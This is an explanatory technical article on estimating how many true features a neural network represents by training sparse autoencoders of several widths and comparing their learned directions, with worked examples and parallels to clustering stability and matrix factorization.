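# Estimating the number of true features by comparing sparse dictionaries of different widths

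## What is being counted, and test data where the answer is known

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The researcher has to choose how many parts the SAE can learn before training it, but nobody knows how many the larger network uses. In December 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge suggested a way to estimate that number. They trained SAEs of many sizes, compared each with the larger ones, and looked for the size at which agreement peaked.

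### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of $d$ numbers. This list is the layer's activation vector, a point in $d$-dimensional space. Its individual coordinates, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

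Directions may be better units than neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that, by assumption, stands for one thing the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each activation vector $x$ is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_G f_G$$

Here $f_g$ is the unit-length direction of feature $g$, and $a_g$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $a_g$ are zero on any one input. We want to estimate $G$, the number of features. The standard name for this picture is the linear representation hypothesis, as in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

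If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, $G$ could never exceed $d$, and the number of neurons would give an upper limit, but superposition removes that limit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them an overcomplete set of directions. An overcomplete set has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

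Shi and colleagues use a small example to show when the overlap does harm. Three features lie in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is present, with strength $t$, measuring the activation vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero leaves the correct strengths, $t, 0, 0$, so two dimensions can represent three features without error in this case. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

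### How a sparse autoencoder looks for them

An SAE sees only the activation vectors. It has one hidden layer of $m$ units, usually with $m$ larger than $d$, and it tries to output the same vector that it received. The first half, the encoder, computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = c_1 u_1 + \dots + c_m u_m$, where each $u_j$ is a learned direction of length 1. This has the same form as the sum of features above, and the hope is that each $u_j$ settles on some $f_g$.

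A latent is a hidden unit together with its direction $u_j$, whether or not it corresponds to any feature. The dictionary is the set of all $m$ directions, and $m$ is its width.

Training adjusts the weights to make a two-part loss small. In Conjecture's version it is

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_j c_j$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the input and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which is the total activation of the SAE's latents multiplied by the coefficient $\alpha$. Without this penalty, a wide SAE could rebuild its inputs from almost any directions that span the space, and there would be no reason to expect the ones it learned to match any features. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every $c_j$ and lengthening every $u_j$,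 which wouldn't make anything sparser. Later designs control sparsity differently. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the few largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. An experimenter who knows the true features can compute L0 for them too. A latent is dead if it has not activated on any input within a stated window. With a plain ReLU, a dead latent tends to stay dead because a unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights.

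### Why the width is worth getting right

The user has to choose $m$, because this training procedure does not find it. The range of plausible choices is large. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. One also cannot infer the number of features from the width of a successful SAE. Shi and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, came with a warning that thirty million latents would not establish that there are thirty million features.

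Conjecture expected that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features would learn either only the most common features or combinations of features that tend to occur together. The second outcome is worse because a user would mistake a combination for a single feature, whereas in the first the learned features are correct but incomplete.

Making a dictionary too wide looks safer than making it too narrow. On their test data, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered almost all the true features with dictionaries from one to eight times as wide as the true count, and recovery fell only slowly beyond that. The main drawback was the extra computation, which is considerable on real models. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, and according to Shi and colleagues, producing the suite took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Someone who knew $G$, even roughly, would know when to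 stop widening the dictionary.

### Measuring whether two dictionaries agree

The estimate rests on comparing sets of directions. For two directions $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The maximum cosine similarity (MCS) of a latent is its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other dictionary. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average MCS over the latents of the narrower dictionary.

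Take a narrow dictionary with two latents in the plane, $p_1 = (1, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a wider one with three, $q_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, $q_2 = (0, 1)$ and $q_3 = (-1, 0)$. All have length 1, so each cosine is just a dot product:

| | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.80 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| $p_2$ | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.96 |

The MMCS is (0.80 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.88.

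The measure takes a maximum so that the order in which an SAE stores its latents makes no difference. Both narrow latents have their best match in $q_1$, which is allowed because the measure doesn't pair directions one to one. $q_2$ and $q_3$ don't affect the score, so a wide dictionary isn't penalized for latents that match nothing in the narrow one. The result also depends on which dictionary's latents we average over. If we match each of the three $q$ to the two $p$ instead, the maxima are 0.96, 0.80 and −0.60, with a mean of about 0.39.

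When the true features are available, they take the place of the narrower dictionary. The average then runs over the $G$ true features, and an MMCS of 1 means that every true feature has an exact counterpart among the latents. Conjecture pointed out that this measure misses redundancy, since extra copies of a feature in the dictionary do not lower the score.

### The 2022 test data

Testing whether an estimate of $G$ works requires data for which $G$ is known. Conjecture made such data by placing 512 true features in a 256-dimensional space, using the following steps.

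1. Draw 512 directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. These are the true features, and they stay fixed.
2. Draw a vector of 512 numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and a random, fixed covariance matrix. Pass each number through the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The values are correlated, because the normal draws were.
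3. Multiply the $g$-th value by $\lambda^g$, with $\lambda$ a little below 1, so that features later in the list fire less often.
4. Rescale all the values so that on average 5 of the 512 features are active on an input. The results are the firing probabilities.
5. Switch each feature on or off at random according to its probability, give each active feature a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and add up the active directions, each times its coefficient. The sum is one input for the SAE.

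*Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), which rebuilt the data from Conjecture's description, lists a decay $\lambda$ of 0.99, which compounds over the 512 features. Ignoring the random factor from step 2, the most common feature fires on about one input in 20 and the rarest on about one in 3,400, and the first hundred features account for nearly two thirds of all activity.

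Step 2 doesn't make clear whether the generator draws new probabilities for every input or draws them once for the whole dataset. The post describes taking "a single sample", which fits either reading. The stated aim was that when one feature is active, certain others should be more likely to be active too, which requires new probabilities for every input. If the probabilities are drawn only once, features with correlated values are similarly common but fire independently of one another. Co-occurrence makes a narrow dictionary more likely to learn mixtures, so drawing the probabilities once would make the data easier.

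The data are fairly easy because the features interfere little with one another. With 512 directions in 256 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, a formula that Shi and colleagues give, implies that at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.044 or more in absolute value. Random directions are only a little worse, typically overlapping by 1/16, or about 0.06. When five features are active, the interference on any one of them is roughly 0.08, compared with an average coefficient of 0.5.

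Simpler methods still fail on this data. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* tested several on its version without correlations. Principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two classical ways of finding directions in data, each reached an MMCS of only 0.17 with the true features. Neither can return more directions than the data has dimensions, and here they mostly returned blends of the most frequent features. K-means, which groups the data into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions, reached 0.56.

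### What a known answer makes possible

An estimator of $G$ uses only the activation vectors and the dictionaries trained on them, not the list of 512 true features. The experimenter has that list and can use it to check whether the estimate is close to 512, and whether it is close for the right reason, which is that the latents lie along the true features. Bricken and colleagues say toy models of this kind played a crucial part in their early progress.

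The second check matters because an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well using the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who planted 3,200 true features as random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with one latent per feature. When all features were equally common, two widely used types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features at the same equal firing rates. A real network has no list of true features to compare against, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction could have missed the failure.

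That experiment had 32 features per dimension, while Conjecture's data had two. Passing the 2022 test is therefore a minimum requirement for an estimator, and only weak evidence that it would work in harder cases. Conjecture's data also contain no noise, and every coefficient comes from the same range, so no feature is systematically stronger than another. The data are also very sparse, with about 1% of features active at a time. This sparsity may account for much of the success on these data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis, finds that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless they are extremely sparse.

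### The assumption behind the question

The test data contains 512 features by construction. Estimating $G$ for a trained network assumes that the network also has a finite list of separate directions, one per feature, that exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Later sections test this assumption, including with features that are not single directions.

The existence of true features was in doubt from the start. Conjecture listed a lack of consistent true features among the possible reasons why language models might behave unlike the test data, and suggested that a spread of directions might describe a feature better than a single direction. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Training an SAE won't settle the question because, as Shi and colleagues observe, it still returns a reconstruction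 when the features violate its assumptions. A comparison of dictionaries can therefore yield a value for $G$ even when no such number exists.

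## Comparing each dictionary with wider ones

Conjecture had no list of true features to score an SAE against, so it compared the SAE with other SAEs. If two SAEs start from different random weights but learn the same directions, those directions probably reflect something in the data. A direction that only one of them learns may be an accident of training.

### The procedure

The estimate takes six steps.

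1. Choose a series of widths that should include $G$. Doubling the width each time covers a large range with few SAEs, for example 256, 512, 1024, 2048, 4096 and 8192.
2. Train an SAE at each width on the same activations, starting each one from its own random weights.
3. Take a dictionary of width $m$ and a wider one of width $m'$. Find the nearest neighbour of each narrower latent in the wider dictionary and record its MCS.
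4. Average these values to get the MMCS of the pair, written $A(m, m')$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with every other dictionary wider than $m$, and average the results into one score, $A(m)$.
6. Do this for every width and plot $A(m)$ against $m$. The estimate of $G$ is the width at which this agreement curve peaks.

The widest dictionary has no score because there is no wider one to compare it with, so the series has to extend past the largest plausible $G$. Conjecture also trained each width with several sparsity penalties, since the best penalty depends on the width, and looked for the peak over the whole grid. The separate starting weights in step 2 matter because two SAEs that start with similar directions might end with similar directions regardless of the data.

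Training the dictionaries takes nearly all the compute. Six widths give 15 pairs to compare, and each comparison is a single matrix multiplication. If training compute grows in proportion to width, training a series of dictionaries, each twice as wide as the last, takes less than twice the compute of training the widest one alone.

Some later work counts the latents whose MCS exceeds a threshold, often 0.9, as well as reporting the mean. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares a smaller and a larger dictionary at each layer of a network trained on molecules. In the early layers, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match above 0.9. In the deeper layers, the mean stayed high but fewer latents exceeded the threshold.

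### Four cases

The method assumes, as Conjecture stated explicitly, that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two SAEs that have both found the true features must therefore agree, but two that failed have no particular reason to fail in the same way. Conjecture then worked through what should happen when the dictionaries are too small or too large. The table uses $G = 512$ as an example.

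| Case | Example widths | Contents of the dictionaries | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the right size | 512 and 512 | True features in both | Maximum |
| One too small | 256 and 512 | Combinations of features, or only the most common ones, in the narrower | Lower |
| One too large | 512 and 1024 | True features in both, plus surplus latents in the wider | About the maximum |
| Both too large | 1024 and 2048 | True features and surplus latents in both | High, but below the maximum |

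Surplus latents in the wider dictionary are not counted in the score when the narrower dictionary has 512 latents. If the narrower dictionary has 1024, half of its own latents are surplus and lower the average. Conjecture expected most surplus latents to die during training, which would leave them pointing in directions that match nothing. Some would start as copies of a true feature, but the sparsity penalty would probably kill all but the most accurate copy.

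The argument for the second case is incomplete. Agreement falls when a latent combines two features, because the latent lies between them and matches neither exactly. But if a narrow dictionary has instead learned the 256 most common features, each of its latents has an exact match in the wider dictionary, and agreement is as high as it can be.

### An idealized agreement curve

Suppose that an SAE learns true features one at a time, the most common first, until it runs out of latents or out of features. Every latent up to the $G$-th then has an MCS of 1 with any wider dictionary. The other $m - G$ latents score only $c$, the chance level, which depends on the dimension and on the width of the wider dictionary but which we can hold fixed here. The mean agreement is

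$$A(m) = \frac{\min(m, G) + \max(m - G, 0)\,c}{m}$$

The second and third columns of the next table apply this formula with $G = 512$ and $c = 0.2$. The last two columns each change one assumption.

| Width $m$ | Mean agreement | Matched latents | Mean if the 256-latent SAE learns pairs | Mean if surplus latents are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.0 | 256 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 512 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
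| 1024 | 0.6 | 512 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2048 | 0.4 | 512 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4096 | 0.3 | 512 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The number of matched latents rises with the width and levels off at $G$. Under the same assumptions, the mean stays at 1 until the width reaches $G$ and then falls towards $c$, so the true count is the width at which the mean starts to fall, rather than a peak.

The mean similarity peaks only if the narrow dictionaries score lower than the right-sized one. In the fourth column, each of the 256 latents points midway between two perpendicular features. Its cosine similarity with either of them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so the mean rises to 1 at width 512 and then falls. The mean rises less if each latent in a narrow dictionary learns a single feature but different SAEs learn different ones, because a 128-latent and a 256-latent dictionary would then share only some features.

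In the last column, the surplus latents are copies of true features that survived training, so the mean stays at 1 however wide the dictionary becomes. Counting matches doesn't help either, because every copy passes the threshold and the count equals the width. To get 512 from such dictionaries, one would have to merge latents that point in nearly the same direction before counting.

Accounts of this method mention both a peak and a plateau, and the table shows how each can arise. If the mean only falls, the series probably started with dictionaries that were already too wide. If the mean stays high to the end of the series, a researcher cannot tell from the mean alone whether all the dictionaries are too narrow or the wide ones contain many copies.

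The matched count is also more useful than the mean when $G$ lies between two of the widths. With 700 true features and the same doubling series, the mean is 1.0 at 512 and about 0.75 at 1024, which only places $G$ between those widths. The matched count rises from 512 to 700 and stays at 700 for larger widths.

The mean can be turned into a similar estimate for any width above $G$, by solving the formula for $G$:

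$$G = \frac{m\,(A(m) - c)}{1 - c}$$

At width 2048, a mean of 0.4 with $c = 0.2$ gives the correct value of 512. The estimate is sensitive to the chance level, especially at larger widths. Wrongly setting $c$ to 0.3 would give 439 from the dictionary with 1024 latents and 293 from the one with 2048.

### Results on planted features

The idealized curve assumes that wide dictionaries contain all the true features. On the 2022 test data, dictionaries of every width from 512 to 4096 recovered almost all of them. Conjecture then hid the true features, applied the procedure, and reported that agreement peaked where the narrower dictionary had the right width and the sparsity penalty was close to its best value.

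The heatmap behind this result is less clear. Agreement is high over a band of widths and penalties that includes widths below 512, and it seems highest at 256 latents, half the true count. This matches the first version of the idealized curve. The 256 most common features account for about 93% of all activity in the test data, so a 256-latent SAE loses little by learning those and ignoring the rest. All of its latents would then have good matches in wider dictionaries. The test therefore supports the claim that agreement falls when a dictionary is too wide, but it is weak evidence that agreement also falls when a dictionary is too narrow.

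In June 2023 another group repeated the toy experiments and published its code, because the original code was proprietary. The group reproduced the plots of feature recovery, dead latents and agreement with wider dictionaries, using a slightly different procedure that compared each dictionary with at most the next two in the series, at the same sparsity penalty. At least two other researchers had by then replicated the toy results separately. These replications make a programming error in the original unlikely. But a replication that generates its data the same way provides little evidence about how the estimate behaves on other data.

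In *Minor sparse coding update*, from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge changed their original recipe. They kept 512 true features but placed them in a space with only 64 dimensions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, twice as much as in the first experiment, so the features interfere more. They also made the feature frequencies follow a power law instead of an exponential decay. They kept agreement and dead latents as indicators but dropped a third one from 2022, which was based on finding widths and penalties at which the loss barely changed.

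SAEs can also miss nearly all the planted features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes SAEs trained on data with 256 true features, including SAEs with exactly 256 latents. They reconstructed their inputs almost as well as possible, but no run recovered all the features. In every setting, an average of at most 3.6% of features had a match, and only 44 of 200 runs contained even one feature with a match above 0.95. The SAEs activated about ten times as large a share of their latents as they should have, and spread each feature over many latents rather than combining features in simple pairs.

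In that situation the first of the four cases doesn't hold, because two dictionaries of the right size might not agree. If their errors are unrelated, agreement should be low at every width and the curve should have no clear peak, so the researcher would at least be able to tell that something was wrong. If the errors are similar from one run to the next, the curve could still have a clear peak.

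*Position* (2025), a position paper on the consistency of SAE features, gives some reason to expect the better outcome. It compares the agreement between separately trained SAEs with how well they recover planted features, matching latents one to one. The two quantities correlate strongly, particularly when the width equals the planted count, so agreement helps judge the quality of a dictionary of the right size. Estimating $G$ requires agreement to be informative at the wrong widths too, and the correlation is weaker there.

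### Dictionaries with more atoms than the truth

Long before researchers used SAEs to recover sparse directions, they studied the problem under the name of dictionary learning. They call the directions atoms, and their algorithms usually search for the best few atoms for each example, whereas an SAE computes all its activations in one pass. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2022) asked what happens when the dictionary has more atoms than the data requires.

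Their recovery error is closely related to the MMCS. For each true atom, they take the squared distance to the nearest learned atom, and then average over the true atoms. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so

$$\text{recovery error} = 2\,(1 - \text{MMCS})$$

except that they treat opposite directions as the same. In the first experiment, 70 true atoms in 50 dimensions generated 300 training examples, with three atoms active in each. Sulam and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 70 and 500 atoms. Recovery improved as the dictionary grew past 70, up to a point, after which 300 examples were too few to train it. Larger training sets gave better recovery.

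In a broader set of experiments, they trained an oversized dictionary and then cut it back to the true size by keeping the atoms that the data used most. When the number of active atoms was 6% of the dimension, this reduced the recovery error at least tenfold compared with training at the true size from the start, which corresponds to an increase in MMCS from about 0.96 to at least 0.996. The improvement was smaller when they used an L1 penalty like the one in Conjecture's SAEs.

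They also proved a bound that shows how the amount of data comes in. With $k$ atoms active in each example, $n$ examples and $m$ learned atoms in $d$ dimensions,

$$\frac{k}{4} \times \text{recovery error} \;\le\; R_1 - \zeta\,(k-1) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,m \log n}{n}}\right)$$

Here $R_1$ is the training error when the dictionary may use only one atom per example, and $\zeta$ is a correction that depends on how much the atoms overlap. A wider dictionary can lower the first term, but the last term grows with the square root of $m$ unless the number of examples grows too. Doubling the width requires about twice as much data to keep the bound the same. If SAEs of increasing width are trained on a fixed dataset, their agreement could therefore fall at large widths for lack of data, even if $G$ were larger than those widths. The bound doesn't explain why training finds better dictionaries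 when they are wider, a question Sulam and colleagues left open.

Their findings support the part of the idealized curve that assumes a latent scores either 1 or $c$, with little in between. In a dictionary of 90 atoms trained on data with 70 true ones, each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or clearly far from all of them. The distant atoms were also the ones that the data rarely used, which gives a second way to count the true atoms. However, the experiment compared learned atoms with true ones, not with atoms from a second dictionary, so it does not show whether two oversized dictionaries would have the same surplus atoms.

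The point where the matched count levels off is a less accurate guide, because training at exactly the true size doesn't reliably find every feature. The count may therefore level off at a larger width than the formula gives. Suppose an SAE with 512 latents finds 460 of the 512 features, and one with 640 latents finds them all. Between those widths, the count rises from 460 to 512 while the mean falls from 0.92 to 0.84. The mean still gives an estimate of 512, but a researcher who stopped at the 512-latent dictionary would count only 460 features. Conjecture saw no such benefit from extra width on its own data.

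### The same idea in clustering

By the early 2000s, statisticians were already using agreement to choose the size of a model. A clustering algorithm sorts data points into $K$ groups, and the user has to supply $K$. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the standard method, which is to draw several random subsamples of the data, cluster each into $K$ groups, and measure how much the results differ. The user repeats this for each candidate $K$ and picks the value with the smallest difference.

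The reasoning is close to Conjecture's. Suppose the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. With $K = 4$, the algorithm finds the same clusters in every subsample. With $K = 2$, it can cut the square horizontally or vertically, and with $K = 5$, it has to split one of the four clusters, so in both cases the result may change with the subsample.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál objected in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this picture depends on symmetry. Many clustering algorithms try to minimize an objective function. K-means, for example, uses the average squared distance from each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. The paper proved that if one clustering has a lower value of this function than all others, an algorithm that finds the minimum will return that clustering every time once it has enough data. The result is then perfectly stable, whether or not $K$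 is right. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no clusters, yet k-means is stable on them for every $K$. A follow-up paper, *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, settled the main question the first paper left open, showing that for distributions with finite support, the stability of k-means depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

One of their examples has two obvious clusters, with half the points spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. With $K = 3$, k-means has two equally good solutions, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, so it is unstable, as the recipe requires. Splitting an interval in two lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre within it from 1.33 to 0.33, so the better solution splits whichever interval holds more points. If a tiny share of the points moves from the left interval to the right, k-means with enough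 data always returns 2, 13 and 15. $K = 3$ is then stable, even though there are still only two clusters.

Comparing with larger values of $K$, as the SAE method does, doesn't remove this problem. Take the version with slightly more points on the right. The best centres are

- 2 and 14 for $K = 2$,
- 2, 13 and 15 for $K = 3$,
- 1, 3, 13 and 15 for $K = 4$.

When $K = 2$, one of the two centres reappears at $K = 3$ and neither does at $K = 4$, for an average match of 25%. When $K = 3$, two of the three centres reappear at $K = 4$, a match of 67%. The wrong number, $K = 3$, scores higher than the right one, $K = 2$, because an evenly filled interval can be divided again and the halves persist. Each planted feature in the 2022 data is a single direction that cannot be divided, but features in language models may be divisible.

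Comparison with larger models does help when the model is too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters centred at $(-5,-7)$, $(-5,7)$ and $(5,7)$. With $K = 2$ and clusters of equal weight, k-means nearly always merges the top two, so repeated runs at $K = 2$ agree and the usual recipe gives no sign of a problem. But the merged centre is near $(0,7)$, about five units from the nearest centre in a correct solution with $K = 3$. Similarly, if SAEs of one width always combine the same two features, they will agree with each other, and only a comparison with a wider SAE would reveal the combination.

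Real algorithms do better than the theorem suggests because different random starts can lead them to different solutions. The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best possible solution, but k-means often stops at one that is only locally best. von Luxburg reviews a proof for two well-separated clusters in one dimension. If k-means starts with three centres and at least one in each cluster, the centres stay in the clusters where they began. About half the runs split the first cluster and half split the second. With two centres, one in each cluster, all runs agree. Random starts thus produce the disagreement that the recipe needs when $K$ is too large. When $K$ is too small, the result can be stable or unstable. In the example with three clusters, giving one of them 60% of the weight is enough to make $K = 2$ unstable.

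SAE training resembles this second setting because it also starts from random weights and has many locally best solutions, so surplus latents could plausibly end up in different places in different SAEs. But von Luxburg warns that the conclusions hold only when the true number of clusters is around 10, not 100. With many clusters, the position of one boundary has little effect on the total, and random starts become less likely to place a centre in every cluster. She calls asking whether a dataset has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". Even the smallest plausible feature counts for language models are well above that range.

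She also warns that instability between clusterings changes with $K$ even when the data has no clusters, so a minimum in the raw score may not reflect real structure. This applies directly to the agreement curve. Some protocols divide the score by its value on data without structure. For dictionaries, the chance level $c$ has a similar role.

### Choosing the number of parts in matrix factorization

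Clustering assigns each data point to one group, but an activation vector is a sum of several features. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) is closer to an SAE because it approximates each data point as a sum of a few of $K$ learned parts. The data, the parts and their weights must all be nonnegative, and the user again has to choose $K$.

One common way to choose it uses almost the same formula as the MMCS. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* gives the dissimilarity between two runs with $K$ parts each. If $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between part $j$ of the first run and part $k$ of the second, the dissimilarity is

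$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \max_k C_{jk} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_j C_{jk}\right)$$

The terms in the bracket are the mean maximum correlations in the two directions, so the dissimilarity is one minus a two-way MMCS. The same paper tests it on simulated brain-cell recordings with three planted firing sequences, using a version of NMF that can learn patterns spread over time. For each $K$ from 1 to 10, it runs the algorithm 20 times and averages the dissimilarity over the runs. In many cases, and under several kinds of noise, the average was lowest at the true value of three.

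A two-way average still misses duplicates. Suppose there are two true parts, $a$ and $b$, and $K = 3$. One run returns $a$, $a$ and $b$, and the other returns $a$, $b$ and $b$. Every part has a perfect match in the other run, so the dissimilarity is zero at the wrong $K$. One-to-one matching, in which each part is matched only once, would pair an $a$ with a $b$ and lower the similarity score. For SAEs, the choice of matching rule seems to matter less than this example suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares both rules on SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Nearest-neighbour scores were only slightly higher than one-to-one scores, and the two followed very similar trends. But these SAEs had equal widths, and a much wider SAE has more room for duplicates.

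In biology, where nobody knows the true number of parts, researchers have checked the chosen $K$ against evidence that agreement between runs cannot provide. *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression* chose 21 patterns for images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos. The patterns resembled a map of the embryo that biologists had made by destroying cells with a laser and seeing which body parts went missing. Networks built from six of the patterns also reproduced 10 of the 11 known links in a well-studied group of genes.

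In *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* (2024), Cahill, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to 4,345 genes in the mouse brain. They ran NMF 100 times at each $K$ from 8 to 30. The instability score was lowest at 11 patterns (0.020), compared with 0.04 at 12 and 0.03 at 13. It had risen to 0.14 by $K = 30$, even though 30 patterns reconstructed the data somewhat better than 11.

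It is hard to call 11 the number of regions in a mouse brain, because the expert atlas that Cahill and colleagues used for comparison has 12 regions at its coarsest level, 66 at the next and 868 in total. One of the 11 patterns also appeared to capture noise spread across the whole brain, so a pattern can be stable without corresponding to a region. The method found a level of detail at which NMF gives repeatable results on this data, but there are finer regions that it did not separate. Likewise, an agreement peak for SAEs could mark the finest level of detail that training reproduces reliably, even though finer features exist.

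The practice remains common in brain research. *OFC-induced network modularity improves positive symptoms and attentional alertness in schizophrenia*, for example, describes choosing a number of components from 2 to 15 by running NMF from 100 random starts and considering both stability and reconstruction error. None of these NMF searches went beyond 30 parts, and each used at least 20 runs at every candidate value. The SAE version involves hundreds of features or more, usually with a single run at each width.

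## Setting sparsity and training length at every width

The agreement curve plots agreement against width alone, but the dictionary an SAE learns also depends on how strongly training enforces sparsity and how long it runs. If either setting suits some widths better than others, agreement will rise and fall for reasons unrelated to $G$.

### The workable range of penalties

Conjecture first varied the penalty coefficient $\alpha$ while keeping the width at the true count of 512. The SAE recovered the true features well when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and about 0.3, and poorly outside that range.

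A simple case shows what the penalty does. Suppose one feature is active with strength $a$ and one latent points exactly along it, so that training only has to set the latent's activation $c$. Multiplying Conjecture's loss by $d$ gives

$$(a - c)^2 + \frac{\alpha d}{m}\,c, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad c = a - \frac{\alpha d}{2m}$$

The activation is too small by $\alpha d/2m$, and a feature weaker than that doesn't activate the latent. With 256 dimensions and 512 latents, the shortfall is $\alpha/4$. That is 0.0075 at the bottom of the workable range of $\alpha$ and 0.075 at the top, compared with an average coefficient of 0.5. At $\alpha = 4$, even the strongest feature would not activate the latent. Below the workable range, the penalty is too weak to favour the true directions.

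### Why wider dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties

Conjecture then varied width and penalty together and plotted recovery as a heatmap. The boundary beyond which the penalty was too strong ran diagonally across the heatmap, so wider dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties. This is why Conjecture searched the whole grid of widths and penalties.

In the formula above, the coefficient appears only in the ratio $\alpha/m$, because Conjecture's loss divides the penalty by the width. This explains the diagonal, since points with the same $\alpha/m$ form a diagonal line on logarithmic axes. Surplus latents that stay silent add nothing to the total activation, but they increase $m$ and so weaken the penalty on the latents that fire. To have the same effect as 0.03 to 0.3 at width 512, the coefficient at width 4096 must range from 0.24 to 2.4.

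A reader of the 2022 post had guessed from the plots that a division like this might be responsible. In June 2023, the group that had replicated the toy experiments confirmed the guess while extending the experiments to a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The diagonals matched a constant ratio of width to coefficient. When the group removed the division, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly", one coefficient worked over a broad range of widths.

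The artefact can distort an estimate of $G$. If a researcher uses the divided penalty and holds $\alpha$ fixed, each doubling of the width halves the effective penalty. An effective penalty of 0.3 at width 512 falls to 0.0375 at width 4,096, which is just inside the workable range, and falls below that range at width 8,192. Agreement could then drop at the largest widths because the penalty is too weak, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to width. Searching the whole grid reduces this risk.

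### A wrong L0 gives wrong directions

Removing the division doesn't make one level of sparsity correct for every width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 features were active at a time. The SAEs were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the user can set L0 directly. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

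At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions, so the mixtures were not a failure of optimization. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain this with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE that may use only one latent per input. Suppose $f_1$ is active alone 40% of the time, both are active 40% of the time, and neither is active otherwise, always with strength 1. A latent along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ whenever both are active, for an average error of 0.4. A latent along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ makes a small error in both cases, for an average of 0.154. However, its cosine similarity with $f_1$ is about 0.83, which would fail the usual matching threshold of 0.9.

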